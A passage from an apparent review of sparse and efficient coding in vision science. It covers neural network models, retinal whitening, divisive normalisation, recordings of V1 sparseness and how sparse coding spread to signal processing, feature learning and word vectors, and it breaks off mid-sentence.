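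In *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski treated an overcomplete dictionary as a probability model with a two-sided exponential prior. They described the result as a generalisation of independent component analysis. As in Olshausen and Field's model, the coefficients are a non-linear function of the image.

### Sparse coding in a network of neurons

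Peter Földiák had built a network that learns sparse codes six years before Olshausen and Field. In *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (1990), he used on-off units that receive the input directly and inhibit one another. The network has no reconstruction error. It learns by three rules, which Akira Date's 2005 lecture notes set out:

$$\Delta q_{ij} = \beta\,y_i(x_j-q_{ij})$$

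$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\,(y_i y_j-p^2)$$

$$\Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i-p)$$

Here xⱼ is an input, yᵢ is an output, and α, β and γ are learning rates. The first rule is Hebbian and moves the input weights q of an active unit towards the current input. The second is anti-Hebbian and changes the strength w of the inhibition between two output units. Two independent units that are each active with probability p will be active together with probability p², and the inhibition between them grows when they coincide more often than that. The third rule raises a unit's threshold t when the unit is active too often and lowers it when the unit is active too rarely.

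The value of p therefore fixes the lifetime sparseness of every unit in advance. Because the second rule also removes correlations, the units cannot all be active for the same inputs, unlike the units in code A of the first section. One demonstration used an 8 by 8 grid of inputs and 16 output units, with images made from the grid's 16 horizontal and vertical lines. The units learned to detect individual lines.

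Each of Földiák's rules uses only signals available at the connection or unit it changes, which makes the network more biologically plausible. But the designer has to choose the level of activity, whereas Olshausen and Field's cost function lets it vary with the image. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a series of later sparse-coding networks, including several with spiking units, back to Földiák's.

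In 2008, Christopher Rozell and colleagues, including Olshausen, published the locally competitive algorithm. It addresses a narrower problem, how a network can find the coefficients for a dictionary that it already has. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and produces an output only when that state passes a threshold. For elements of length 1, the equation is

$$\tau\frac{du_i}{dt} = b_i-u_i-\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}\,a_j$$

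where τ sets the speed. For the L1 penalty, the output aᵢ is uᵢ reduced in size by λ, or zero if uᵢ lies between −λ and λ. The inhibition has the same form as in the 1996 equation, but only units above threshold inhibit others, and the rest are exactly silent.

For the image (2, 2), all three units of the example become active at first. The diagonal unit then gradually pushes the other two below the threshold. It settles at a state of 2.83 and an output of 2.33, while the other two have states of 0.35 and outputs of zero. The network has found the sparsest description, but its units must interact repeatedly to find one for each image, whereas later encoders compute the coefficients in one pass.

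## How did the study of natural scenes change vision science?

Field's 1987 study used photographs as evidence about the visual system. Over the next decade, theorists began to predict the behaviour of neurons from the statistics of scenes, and experimenters began to show animals photographs and films as well as gratings, bars and dots.

In 1981 Simon Laughlin measured the contrasts in a fly's surroundings and found that a cell in the fly's eye responds to them in a way that uses each level of its response range about equally often. A year later, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs calculated how strongly neighbouring photoreceptors would have to inhibit one another to cancel the correlations in natural scenes. Their answer was close to the inhibition measured in the fly.

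### Natural stimuli in experiments

A cell's responses to gratings predict its responses to natural scenes only if the cell is close to linear. Real cells adjust their sensitivity to contrast, saturate, and cannot fire at negative rates, so experimenters had to test natural stimuli directly. In *Reconstruction of Natural Scenes from Ensemble Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, Stanley, Li and Dan (1999) used the activity of 177 cells in the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus to reconstruct scenes with recognisable moving objects.

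Natural stimuli also showed where older models fail. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reports that a linear filter followed by a threshold works reasonably well for some simple stimuli but does not generalise to natural scenes, even in the retina. Deep neural networks predict the retina's responses better but are hard to interpret. Based on one such network, researchers proposed that retinal cells respond to a missing flash in a regular series because several types of input cell converge on them. Later work attributed the correct timing of the response to an inhibitory cell instead.

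### Whitening in the presence of noise

Many ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, have a centre-surround receptive field, in which light at the centre excites the cell and light around it inhibits the cell, or the reverse. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) proposed that the retina whitens its input as far as noise allows. For scenes with a 1/f spectrum, whitening requires a gain proportional to f and removes the correlations between positions.

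Light arrives as individual photons, which adds noise of about equal power at every frequency. Suppose a scene has a power of 1 at 1 cycle per degree and the noise has a power of 0.001. At 30 cycles per degree, the scene's power is only about 0.0011. Whitening multiplies both powers by 900 at that frequency, which raises the scene's power to about 1 and the noise to 0.9.

Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, therefore put a low-pass filter M, which suppresses frequencies dominated by noise, before the whitening filter. Let R be the power of the scene, N² the power of the noise in the input, and N₀² the power of noise added later at synapses. The gain of the two filters together is

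$$K(f) \propto \frac{M(f)}{\sqrt{M(f)^2\left[R(f)+N^2\right]+N_0^2}}$$

At low frequencies, R dominates the denominator, so M cancels and the gain rises with f. At high frequencies, N₀² dominates, so the gain falls as M falls. The gain is therefore highest at intermediate frequencies, as it is for a centre-surround receptive field.

The theory also predicts that as the light level rises, sensitivity to contrast stays constant at low frequencies and grows as the square root of the light level at high frequencies. Atick found that the predicted curves were a good fit to measurements Van Nes and Bouman had made on human observers in 1967. He had to choose several constants, but he used the same values at every light level. He expected the theory to agree only qualitatively with measurements from single cells.

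Atick also used the theory to explain a difference between species. The sensitivities of long- and middle-wavelength cones overlap more in primates than in goldfish, with peaks about 30 nanometres apart in one macaque species and 90 in goldfish. The two cones' signals should therefore be more correlated in primates, which leaves little power in the difference between them. The theory predicts that primates have cells that oppose one cone type in the centre to the other in the surround, while goldfish have cells that oppose the two types at every point. Both kinds of cell exist in the expected animals, but Atick assumed the correlations (0.85 for primates and 0.2 for goldfish) because nobody had measured them adequately.

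### A test with films

In *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996), Dan, Atick and Reid tested whitening over time. They showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from single cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus. In slowly varying parts of a natural scene, power falls as the square of temporal frequency. The cells' power gain rises as the square of temporal frequency between roughly 3 and 15 cycles per second, which should cancel the fall.

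A flat output could also come from cells that fire at random. To test this, the experimenters showed the cells white noise, which has a flat spectrum. If the cells were whitening their input, the spectrum of their response to the noise should rise with frequency. The average deviation from a flat response was about 11 percent for films and 51 percent for white noise. Whitening failed below 3 cycles per second, where a cell would need to combine input over a longer period than its response, which lasts less than 200 milliseconds. It also failed above 15 cycles per second, where noise may dominate.

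This is good evidence that individual cells whiten natural input over time, but it does not show that neighbouring cells are uncorrelated. In *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties*, Graham, Chandler and Field (2006) distinguished two hypotheses about flat spectra. One is that the retina removes correlations. The other, as Graham and Field later described it, is that the retina keeps responses equally large across neurons with receptive fields of different sizes. Equally large responses do not guarantee decorrelation, which also depends on how the neurons are spaced.

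Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, analysed recordings from 152 salamander ganglion cells during natural films. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the scenes, but significant correlations remained. Atick and Redlich never expected complete whitening, so some remaining correlation is compatible with their theory. The test is whether the amount is what the theory predicts for the level of noise.

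### Why does the retina lack Gabor-like filters?

If sparseness is a general goal of the brain, we might expect the retina to have oriented, Gabor-like filters too, but its filters are nearly always circular. Graham calls this the chief criticism of the idea that the brain is sparse, and he considers it fair. He replies that retinal filters give sparser responses than other filters that remove the same amount of correlation, and that sparseness is only one of the brain's goals.

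Another reply is that the optic nerve has no fibres to spare for the extra units that a sparse code needs, whereas V1 has plenty of neurons. According to Virgili and Marre, about 100 million photoreceptors feed about one million ganglion cells in the retina. On this view, the retina removes some pairwise correlation before the signal reaches the optic nerve, and the cortex handles the edges and lines that remain in a whitened image.

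These replies are plausible, but they weaken the original claim. Graham's first reply makes sparseness a way to choose among filters that already decorrelate, and the second reply gives the retina and V1 different constraints. A theory that can assign a new goal or constraint to each stage is hard to refute unless someone measures the constraints before looking at the filters.

### Divisive normalisation

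Decorrelation leaves other dependence behind. No linear code can stop a strong response in one filter from making the responses of another more variable, as Simoncelli and Olshausen pointed out, but Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli showed that division can. In a typical version, with Lᵢ as the linear response of filter i, the output is

$$R_i = \frac{L_i^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j w_{ij}L_j^2}$$

The sum runs over neighbouring filters, and σ² is a constant. If the denominator equals the variance of Lᵢ given its neighbours' responses, the average output is 1 whatever those responses are. Schwartz and Simoncelli chose the weights w to make the outputs for natural images as independent as possible.

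The model predicts that a stimulus can suppress a cell without driving it. Let σ² be 1 and the weight of one neighbour be 0.5. A cell with a linear response of 3 gives an output of 3²/1 = 9 when the neighbour is silent. Adding a stimulus that only the neighbour detects, with a response of 4, lowers the output to 9/(1 + 0.5 × 4²) = 1. Physiologists had observed such suppression from stimuli both inside and outside the receptive field, and Simoncelli and Olshausen judged that the model accounted for it surprisingly well. Others had already used division to describe these effects, but Schwartz and Simoncelli added a way to derive the weights from images.

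Making responses more independent does not always make them sparser. Normalisation makes responses more independent and, as Ruderman and Bialek found with their photographs, less heavy-tailed. But dividing all the responses to one patch by the same number does not change their Treves-Rolls index, so population sparseness on that measure stays the same.

### Sparse codes for sounds

If the principle is general, it should also apply to hearing. Michael Lewicki applied independent component analysis to short stretches of natural sound. Simoncelli and Olshausen reported his early finding that the components resemble gammatone filters, the standard model of fibres in the auditory nerve. A gammatone is a tone that rises quickly and then fades.

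Lewicki's *Efficient coding of natural sounds* (2002) showed that the most efficient filters depend on the kind of sound. Animal calls gave filters like those of a Fourier transform, while environmental sounds such as rustling gave wavelet-like filters. Only the two classes together gave filters whose bandwidths changed with frequency as they do in the auditory nerve. The match therefore depends on an assumption about which mixture of sounds shaped the ear. Schwartz and Simoncelli found that divisive normalisation removes dependence between filters' responses to natural sounds, much as it does for images.

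### Unique hues

Red, green, blue and yellow are called unique hues because each can appear without looking like a mixture of other colours. No one sees a reddish green or a bluish yellow. The retina compares cone signals along different axes, so its cells don't explain these pairs.

Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, looked for an explanation in 503 calibrated images from five collections. They left out scenes with man-made objects, whose colours might reflect human preferences, and ignored where each colour lay in the image. They then:

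1. simulated the responses of the three cone types to over 225 million pixels;
2. used principal components analysis to remove the correlations, and gave each axis equal variance;
3. trained a sparse-coding model on the result, with an L1 penalty and no negative coefficients.

The principal components matched the comparisons that retinal cells make. Kurtosis was 2.4 along the light-dark axis, 7.3 along the axis comparing short-wavelength cones with the other two types, and 30 along the axis comparing long- and middle-wavelength cones. The heavy tails were also lopsided, so the model used separate elements for opposite directions.

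With six dictionary elements, the model learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The red and green elements were never active together, nor were blue and yellow or black and white. The directions in the colour pairs were not exactly opposite, however. When Belsten and colleagues replaced the sparse inference with simple filters and a threshold, red and green overlapped. The model's red and blue elements also responded to a wider range of hues than its green and yellow elements, which resembles how people describe colours.

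The mutual exclusion is the most interesting result, because nobody built it into the model. But Belsten and colleagues tried four to eight elements, and only six gave the familiar set with three exclusive pairs. The method doesn't select six in advance. They also excluded one large collection because its statistics differed substantially from the others. They note that people's unique hues vary, and that attempts to find neurons tuned to these hues have been largely inconclusive. The study offers a possible explanation for the hues but doesn't show that the brain computes them this way.

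### How far has the approach gone beyond V1?

In 1998, van Hateren and Ruderman extended the approach to motion processing in V1. They applied independent component analysis to blocks of film 12 pixels wide, 12 pixels high and 12 frames long, and obtained filters that respond most strongly to movement in one direction, as many V1 cells do.

Efficient coding is harder to apply to later visual areas because, Graham and Field argue, efficiency requires a defined task, and higher vision has many, from recognising objects to predicting motion. Models also predict neurons' responses poorly. Graham and Field cite work from Jack Gallant's laboratory in which models typically predicted less than half of the variance in V1 responses to new natural images, and even less in higher areas.

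In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested whether one simple rule could build a series of visual stages. Each of their network's 11 layers applies nine fixed wavelet filters and then mixes the outputs. Principal components analysis sets the mixing weights, one layer at a time, without labels. After training on 10,000 photographs, early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, shapes and objects.

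The researchers tested whether the last layer's features made sense to people. They showed participants 24 images that had driven a unit to one extreme and asked which of two other sets matched them. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components in every layer | 87% |
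| Trained with labels on a million images | 96% |

Passi and colleagues also used the networks to predict brain activity, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging, in eight people viewing photographs. In the higher visual areas, principal components alone did much better than no training. Adding training with labels helped further in the later layers. With 1,000 images, this combination beat training with labels alone, but with 10,000 the two were about equal.

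The results support learning from image statistics beyond V1, but not sparse coding in particular. The model began with a V1-like stage of wavelet filters, and it used the learning rule that Field had rejected for V1. Passi and colleagues defend this rule with a theory that higher areas, which must learn complex features from few examples, should devote most resources to the features that vary most. Whitening does the opposite, because it gives every direction equal variance. "Efficient coding" can therefore mean opposite things at different stages.

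The theory only partly explains even the retina. Adding a penalty for each spike explains why some cells respond to light and others to dark, and why those that respond to dark are smaller and more numerous. But Virgili and Marre note that the theory does not account for the full variety of ganglion cells, of which mice have at least 32 types. Most versions still assume that cells respond nearly linearly, and natural input differs between animals with their eye size, posture and movements.

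## Does the visual cortex use a sparse code?

The statement that the visual cortex uses a sparse code can mean that few neurons respond strongly at any moment, that their responses are sparser than the structure of the images alone would make them, or that the cortex optimises for sparseness. Recordings support the first meaning well, although estimates of how sparse the activity is differ enormously. The evidence for the other two is much weaker.

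### How sparse is cortical activity?

Energy limits how active the cortex can be. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) summarises two estimates of this limit. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2001 that the brain has enough energy for at most about 15 percent of its neurons to be active at once. In 2003 Peter Lennie put the limit for sustained activity at well under 1 percent. Both limits apply to averages, so one area can exceed them while others are quiet. They also don't determine which neurons fire for which image.

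In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant (2000) recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. Each monkey looked at a fixed spot while a film showed what would cross the neuron's receptive field if the animal were looking around a photograph. The smallest films covered only the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can make the cell fire, and others were two, three or four times as wide. They measured sparseness with the rescaled Treves-Rolls index, on which higher percentages mean sparser responses.

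| Width of the film, in receptive fields | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime sparseness | 41% | 52% | 61% | 62% |
| The same, with responses averaged over each fixation | 23% | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| Kurtosis of responses pooled over all neurons | 4.1 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 10.2 |

These are moderate values. A neuron with exponentially distributed firing rates would score about 50 percent, and an on-off neuron with a score of 62 percent would be on for 38 percent of the frames. Vinje and Gallant used the pooled kurtosis as their evidence for population sparseness, but it combines neurons from separate recordings. It also rises if some neurons fire more than others.

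Tang, Zhang and colleagues observed about a thousand neurons at once in each of two awake macaques (*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, 2018). They used two-photon imaging, in which a laser microscope tracks a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell. The monkeys saw 2,250 patches of natural scenes. On average, 6.0 of 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 4.1 of 982 in the other responded to an image at more than half of their own maximum, which is less than 0.5 percent of the neurons observed in each animal.

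Some of the gap between 0.5 and 38 percent comes from the measure. A neuron's maximum is its strongest response to any image in the set, so the half-maximum threshold tends to rise as the set grows. If responses were exponentially distributed, a neuron would pass half its maximum for about 9 percent of the images in a set of 100, but for only about 2 percent in a set of 2,250. Its Treves-Rolls index would be 0.5 in both cases. The neurons in the study responded more sparsely than that, but the 99.5 percent below the threshold were not necessarily silent. Tang and colleagues chose a high threshold partly because their calcium signal misses responses below about 10 spikes per second.

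They also found that the average neuron responded above half its maximum to about 0.5 percent of the images, and took this as a sign that lifetime and population sparseness occur together. But with this kind of count, the average share of images that activate a neuron always equals the average share of neurons that an image activates, as in the toy codes in the first section.

Their decoding test is more informative. A simple classifier used the neurons' responses on a single trial to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen. It was right 54 percent of the time for one monkey and 38 percent for the other, compared with 0.04 percent for guessing. With only the strongest 0.5 percent of responses, accuracy was still 28 and 21 percent. However, reaching 99 percent of the full accuracy took the strongest 40 percent of responses in one monkey and 30 percent in the other. A few strong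 responses therefore carry a disproportionate share of the information, but the weaker ones also carry a good deal.

In the largest survey, Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute (2020) imaged nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of 243 mice. Graham cites their conclusion that responses were highly sparse in every area and layer and for every kind of stimulus. The stimuli included gratings as well as natural scenes, so this result does not show that the code is specially suited to natural scenes.

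Imaging may exaggerate sparseness. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared imaging with electrodes in awake mice under closely matched conditions. A larger share of neurons appeared responsive in the electrode recordings, and neurons appeared more selective in the imaging. Electrodes have their own bias towards large neurons with high firing rates, according to *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*. Földiák also points out that experimenters move on when they cannot find what a neuron responds to, so the most selective neurons tend to drop out of the sample.

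The newest electrode recordings show much less sparseness than the imaging does. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, analysed 443 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area. They trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses, then gave the networks 1.2 million images. They measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, which is 2 for an exponential distribution. About 71 percent of V1 neurons and 82 percent of V4 neurons scored below 2.

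Many of these less sparse neurons fire steadily when the screen is blank. One kind of visual feature raises their firing and another lowers it, so a low rate can also be informative. Karantzas and colleagues describe visual cortical neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. The exact proportions are uncertain, because the predicted skewness of V1 neurons correlated only moderately with the recorded skewness (0.54), and electrodes are more likely to pick up neurons that fire a lot. Still, these biases alone could not explain why specific features suppress some neurons.

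### Is the code sparser than the images make it?

Almost any local filter gives heavy-tailed responses to natural images, largely because contrast varies from place to place. An experiment therefore needs a baseline to show that the cortex itself adds sparseness.

Vinje and Gallant recorded each neuron's responses to films of different widths with the same centre. The responses became sparser as the films grew wider. In a subset of 36 neurons, suppression by the surroundings was about 4.5 times as common as excitation. The neurons' responses also became less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a film as a direction in space and measured the angle between pairs of neurons. The angle would be 0 degrees for two neurons with the same pattern of responses and 90 degrees for two that never responded to the same frames. The mean angle rose from 51 to 67 degrees with the widest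 films.

This is good evidence that the cortex does more than apply a fixed filter to the centre of the image. But when Vinje and Gallant tested 22 neurons with rapid sequences of gratings, the sparseness of the responses did not differ significantly from that with natural films. The suppression may therefore make responses sparser for any stimulus with oriented patterns.

Another comparison uses images with scrambled phases, which keep a scene's power spectrum but lose its edges. Emmanouil Froudarakis and colleagues made this comparison in mice in 2014, in what Tang and colleagues credit as the first direct measurement of population sparseness. Populations of up to 500 V1 neurons responded more sparsely to natural films than to scrambled ones, and the sparser responses were easier to decode. The difference appeared in anaesthetised mice and in active ones, but not in mice that were awake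 and still. V1 therefore responds to the structure Field had identified, but it may not add sparseness of its own, because a bank of linear filters also responds more sparsely to intact scenes.

Rieger, Gegenfurtner and colleagues (2013), in *BOLD responses in human V1 to local structure in natural scenes*, scrambled the phases of photographs to test whether a sparse code saves energy. When they passed the photographs through a bank of Gabor filters, the kurtosis of the outputs fell from 12.3 for intact scenes to 1.6 for fully scrambled ones (a Gaussian scores 0), while overall contrast stayed the same. They then showed the pictures to four people and measured activity in V1 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects changes in blood oxygen. The response was the same at every level of scrambling, but it changed clearly when they lowered the contrast.

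The response could have stayed the same because later brain areas compensated for a difference in V1. To check, Rieger and colleagues tracked brain activity by the millisecond in nine other people by recording the magnetic fields it produces. Scrambling had no effect during the first 80 milliseconds, when signals first reach V1.

The method measures the total activity of many neurons, not how that activity is spread among them, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledge, so these results do not show that V1's code is equally sparse for both kinds of picture. But the flat response does challenge the argument from energy. The responses (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), compared earlier, add up to 2 and 4, but their squares add up to 4 in both cases. If firing were proportional to the output of the filters, total activity should have risen as scrambling spread the responses out. If it were proportional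 to the square of the output, total activity would be the same for both sets, and a sparse code would save no energy. The second possibility fits the older theory that V1 measures contrast energy.

A third comparison is across development. In Olshausen and Field's simulation, coefficients became sparser as the dictionary adapted to natural scenes, so V1 responses might also be expected to become sparser with visual experience. In *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) tested this by showing natural films to ferrets of different ages. Both population and lifetime sparseness decreased with visual experience. They also found that rats had sparser responses under anaesthesia than when awake. They concluded that V1 is not actively optimised for sparseness.

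The ferret result counts against a simple version of the theory, but a sparse-coding model can also become less sparse as it learns. A network early in training that barely responds to anything has a very sparse code but reconstructs its input very poorly, so it can lower its total loss by becoming more active. Anaesthesia may likewise make activity sparse without improving the code. Over shorter periods, experience can make activity sparser. Homann, Kim and colleagues found that V1 responses to a set of images became sparser over several days of passive exposure, mainly because neurons with low or moderate activity responded less.

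### Do the learned filters match real ones?

If the cortex optimises sparseness, an algorithm that does the same should learn filters that match cortical receptive fields in detail. In 1998 Hans van Hateren and Arjen van der Schaaf compared filters learned by independent component analysis with simple cells in macaques. The distributions of frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length and length-to-width ratio matched well, but the distributions of preferred frequency did not. The learned filters clustered near the finest scale the pixels allowed, while real cells cover a wide range of scales.

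Dario Ringach found a mismatch in shape in 2002. Many of the macaque cells he measured had broad receptive fields with only one or two light or dark regions, whereas sparse coding and independent component analysis mostly produced elongated edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the problem to the kind of sparseness in these models. Olshausen and Field's penalty limits the size of the coefficients. Rehn and Sommer instead limited the number of active units:

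$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 + \theta\,\|b\|_0$$

Here x is the image, x̂ is its reconstruction, and ‖b‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients, so each active unit costs θ however strongly it responds. Consider a single element of length 1 that matches the image with strength b. Using it lowers the error term by b²/2, so the best coefficient is

$$a = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } |b|>\sqrt{2\theta} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

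With θ = 0.5, the threshold is 1. A match of 2.83 keeps its full strength, whereas an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 would shrink it to 2.33. A match of 0.6 is set to zero, but the L1 penalty would leave a coefficient of 0.1.

Finding the best set of active units is very hard when elements overlap, so Rehn and Sommer built a network that approximates the solution through competition between similar units. They trained it on whitened natural images, with three times as many units as input dimensions. The shapes it learned were distributed much like those in cats and monkeys, probably because large coefficients are penalized no more than small ones, which favors having some broad elements that can each account for a lot of the image.

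The better fit counts in favour of sparse coding, but it came from changing the definition of sparseness after the original one had failed. The change may also be unnecessary, because models with an L1 penalty can produce the same general variety of shapes if they have at least four times as many units as pixels. Neither kind of model has nearly as many units per input as the real V1, which has hundreds of neurons per input fibre.

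### Can other goals explain the same filters?

Even a perfect match would not show that the cortex optimises sparseness, because several other goals lead to the same filters. Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, obtained them from a network trained to represent a pattern the same way when it shifts position.

*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) offers a general explanation. Many models, including sparse coding and independent component analysis, can be rewritten as a rule of roughly the form

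$$\Delta w \propto x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

where x is the input, w is the set of weights on one neuron and f is a curve that relates the neuron's response to the amount of learning. If f is a straight line, the rule depends only on correlations and finds principal components. If f is curved, the rule is also sensitive to higher-order structure. In natural images, a broad class of curves leads to oriented receptive fields. The filters may therefore reveal more about the images than about the precise goal of the system that learned them.

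Networks trained only to classify images also tend to learn Gabor-like filters in their first layer. Graham sees this as support for sparse coding. He thinks the world has sparse structure, so a system that learns almost any task from natural inputs will end up with sparse representations, even if nothing in its training rewards them. He may be right, but sparseness would then be a by-product of learning other things, and Gabor-like filters in V1 would not be evidence that the cortex optimises sparseness itself.

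Some recordings fit a code that maximizes information at a given mean firing rate better than one that maximizes sparseness. In 2011 Ben Willmore, James Mazer and Jack Gallant measured lifetime sparseness in macaque areas V1, V2 and V4 and found that it does not increase from one area to the next, as it might if each stage made the code sparser. Responses in all three areas were close to exponentially distributed. The exponential has the highest entropy of all distributions of firing rates with a given mean, so a neuron that uses it can carry the most information for a fixed number of spikes, as long as noise is low. On this account, neurons keep their mean rate low to save energy, and moderate sparseness results from carrying as much information as possible at that rate.

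Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 while the mice viewed 2,800 natural images, then applied principal components analysis to the responses. The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the responses were spread over a very large number of dimensions, but not equally. They argued that if the variance fell much more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response.

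This finding is evidence against a code whose units are all uncorrelated and equally variable, because the principal components of such a code would all have the same variance. It does not show whether the code is sparse, because principal components cannot distinguish a sparse code from a dense one with the same correlations.

Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell (2015) questioned whether a very sparse code would benefit the brain. They argued that sparse codes generalise poorly, because similar inputs may activate few of the same neurons. They also argued that inhibitory cells and synapses with no current effect could provide the fast learning and large memory that others had credited to sparse coding. Their argument is strongest against extreme sparseness. In a moderately sparse code, similar inputs still activate some of the same neurons, and the decoding results from macaques suggest that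 this overlap is substantial in V1.

Graham's reply about the retina, that sparseness is only one of the brain's goals, also applies to V1, and he adds that brains need not fully optimise it. Olshausen and Field's cost function already balances sparseness against accuracy, so evidence that V1 is not as sparse as possible does not refute their theory. But the theory is compatible with almost any level of sparseness as long as λ, the weight on sparseness, is free. A real test would have to fix λ in advance, for example from the energy that spikes use.

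Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, take a step in this direction. Their model neurons send whole numbers of spikes, which vary at random around a mean rate according to a Poisson distribution. Each neuron has a baseline rate r, which the current image multiplies by a factor y. The information this change conveys is

$$D = r\,(y\ln y-y+1)$$

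and the model's objective counts it as a cost. Tripling a baseline of 1 spike costs 1.3 units, while tripling a baseline of 0.1 costs 0.13. The model therefore favours low baseline rates without a separate penalty on activity. When Vafaii and Yates gave this cost more weight, the neurons fired less and the code became sparser. The same change had no such effect on a comparison model with Gaussian noise, even though its responses could not be negative either. The result gives a reason for spiking neurons in particular to use sparse codes, but the weight on the cost is still a free choice, and the test used simulated neurons instead of recordings from V1.

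## How did sparse coding reach the study of artificial neural networks?

Olshausen and Field's algorithm can be useful even if V1 does not optimise sparseness. It needs only a large collection of vectors (lists of numbers) that are roughly sums of a few recurring patterns. The vectors can describe image patches, words, or the activity inside an artificial network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding, and they cite Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper first. But a citation in a later survey is weak evidence of influence. The papers published between the two provide better evidence through what they cited, which methods they borrowed, and who wrote them.

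### Signal processing

Engineers wanted to describe sounds and images with a few elements of an overcomplete dictionary, partly to compress them and remove noise. In 1993 Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published matching pursuit, which chooses one element at a time:

1. Measure how well each element matches the signal.
2. Take the best match and subtract its contribution.
3. Repeat with what remains.

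Scott Chen, David Donoho and Michael Saunders published basis pursuit in 1998. It chooses all the coefficients together, by finding the exact reconstruction with the smallest L1:

$$\min_a \sum_i |a_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad x=\sum_i a_i\phi_i$$

The three-element dictionary used earlier shows the difference. For the signal (2, 1), the two methods give these coefficients:

| Method | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Diagonal | L1 |
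|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.12 | 3.12 |
| Basis pursuit | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Matching pursuit starts with the diagonal, which is the best single match, and then needs both other elements to correct the error, for a total of three. Basis pursuit needs only two.

Both methods take the dictionary as given. K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, also learns the dictionary. Each signal may use at most k elements. The algorithm finds the coefficients with a pursuit method and then revises the elements one at a time. For each element, it looks only at the signals that use it and replaces the element with the pattern that best accounts for the error the other elements leave in those signals.

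Matching pursuit is older than Olshausen and Field's algorithm, so it cannot have come from their work. The version of basis pursuit that tolerates some error minimises the same cost as their model does with an L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary, but this similarity alone does not show that one influenced the other. The link to K-SVD is firmer, because Aharon and colleagues discussed Olshausen and Field's work as an earlier approach to learning a dictionary.

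### Learning useful features

In the 2000s, machine-learning researchers used sparse coding to learn features from unlabelled data for use in tasks such as classification. In 2006 Honglak Lee, Andrew Ng and colleagues published faster algorithms for solving Olshausen and Field's sparse coding problem. They also used the resulting codes to model suppression in V1.

In the same year, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained an encoder to predict a sparse code and a decoder to rebuild the input from it. The learned features resembled pen strokes when the inputs were handwritten digits, and Gabor functions when they were natural images. Ng taught students a simple "sparse autoencoder" in his 2011 lecture notes. Its penalty pushes each unit's average activity over the training data towards a small target, such as 0.05. This controls lifetime sparseness, as the fixed activity level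 in Földiák's network did.

Researchers used these autoencoders to improve performance on other tasks. These usually took pixels or other raw data as input, whereas later sparse autoencoders take the activations of a trained network that someone wants to understand.

### Words as sums of meanings

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that a program computes for a word from the other words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, but a single number in the list rarely means anything. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used sparse coding with an L1 penalty to turn such vectors into vectors 10 or 20 times as long, in which more than 90 percent of the entries are zero.

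Faruqui and colleagues tested whether the new dimensions made sense to people by showing them sets of five words, four that ranked high on one dimension and one that ranked low. In one set, the low-ranking word was "identity" and the others were "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". People picked out the low-ranking word 57 percent of the time with the original vectors and 71 percent with the sparse ones, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Faruqui and colleagues cited Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the idea of an overcomplete code and Lee's 2006 paper for the method, so they drew on vision research through both papers.

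Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, offered a reason to expect such structure. Under their model of how text arises, a word that occurs f₁ times in one sense and f₂ times in another has a vector close to

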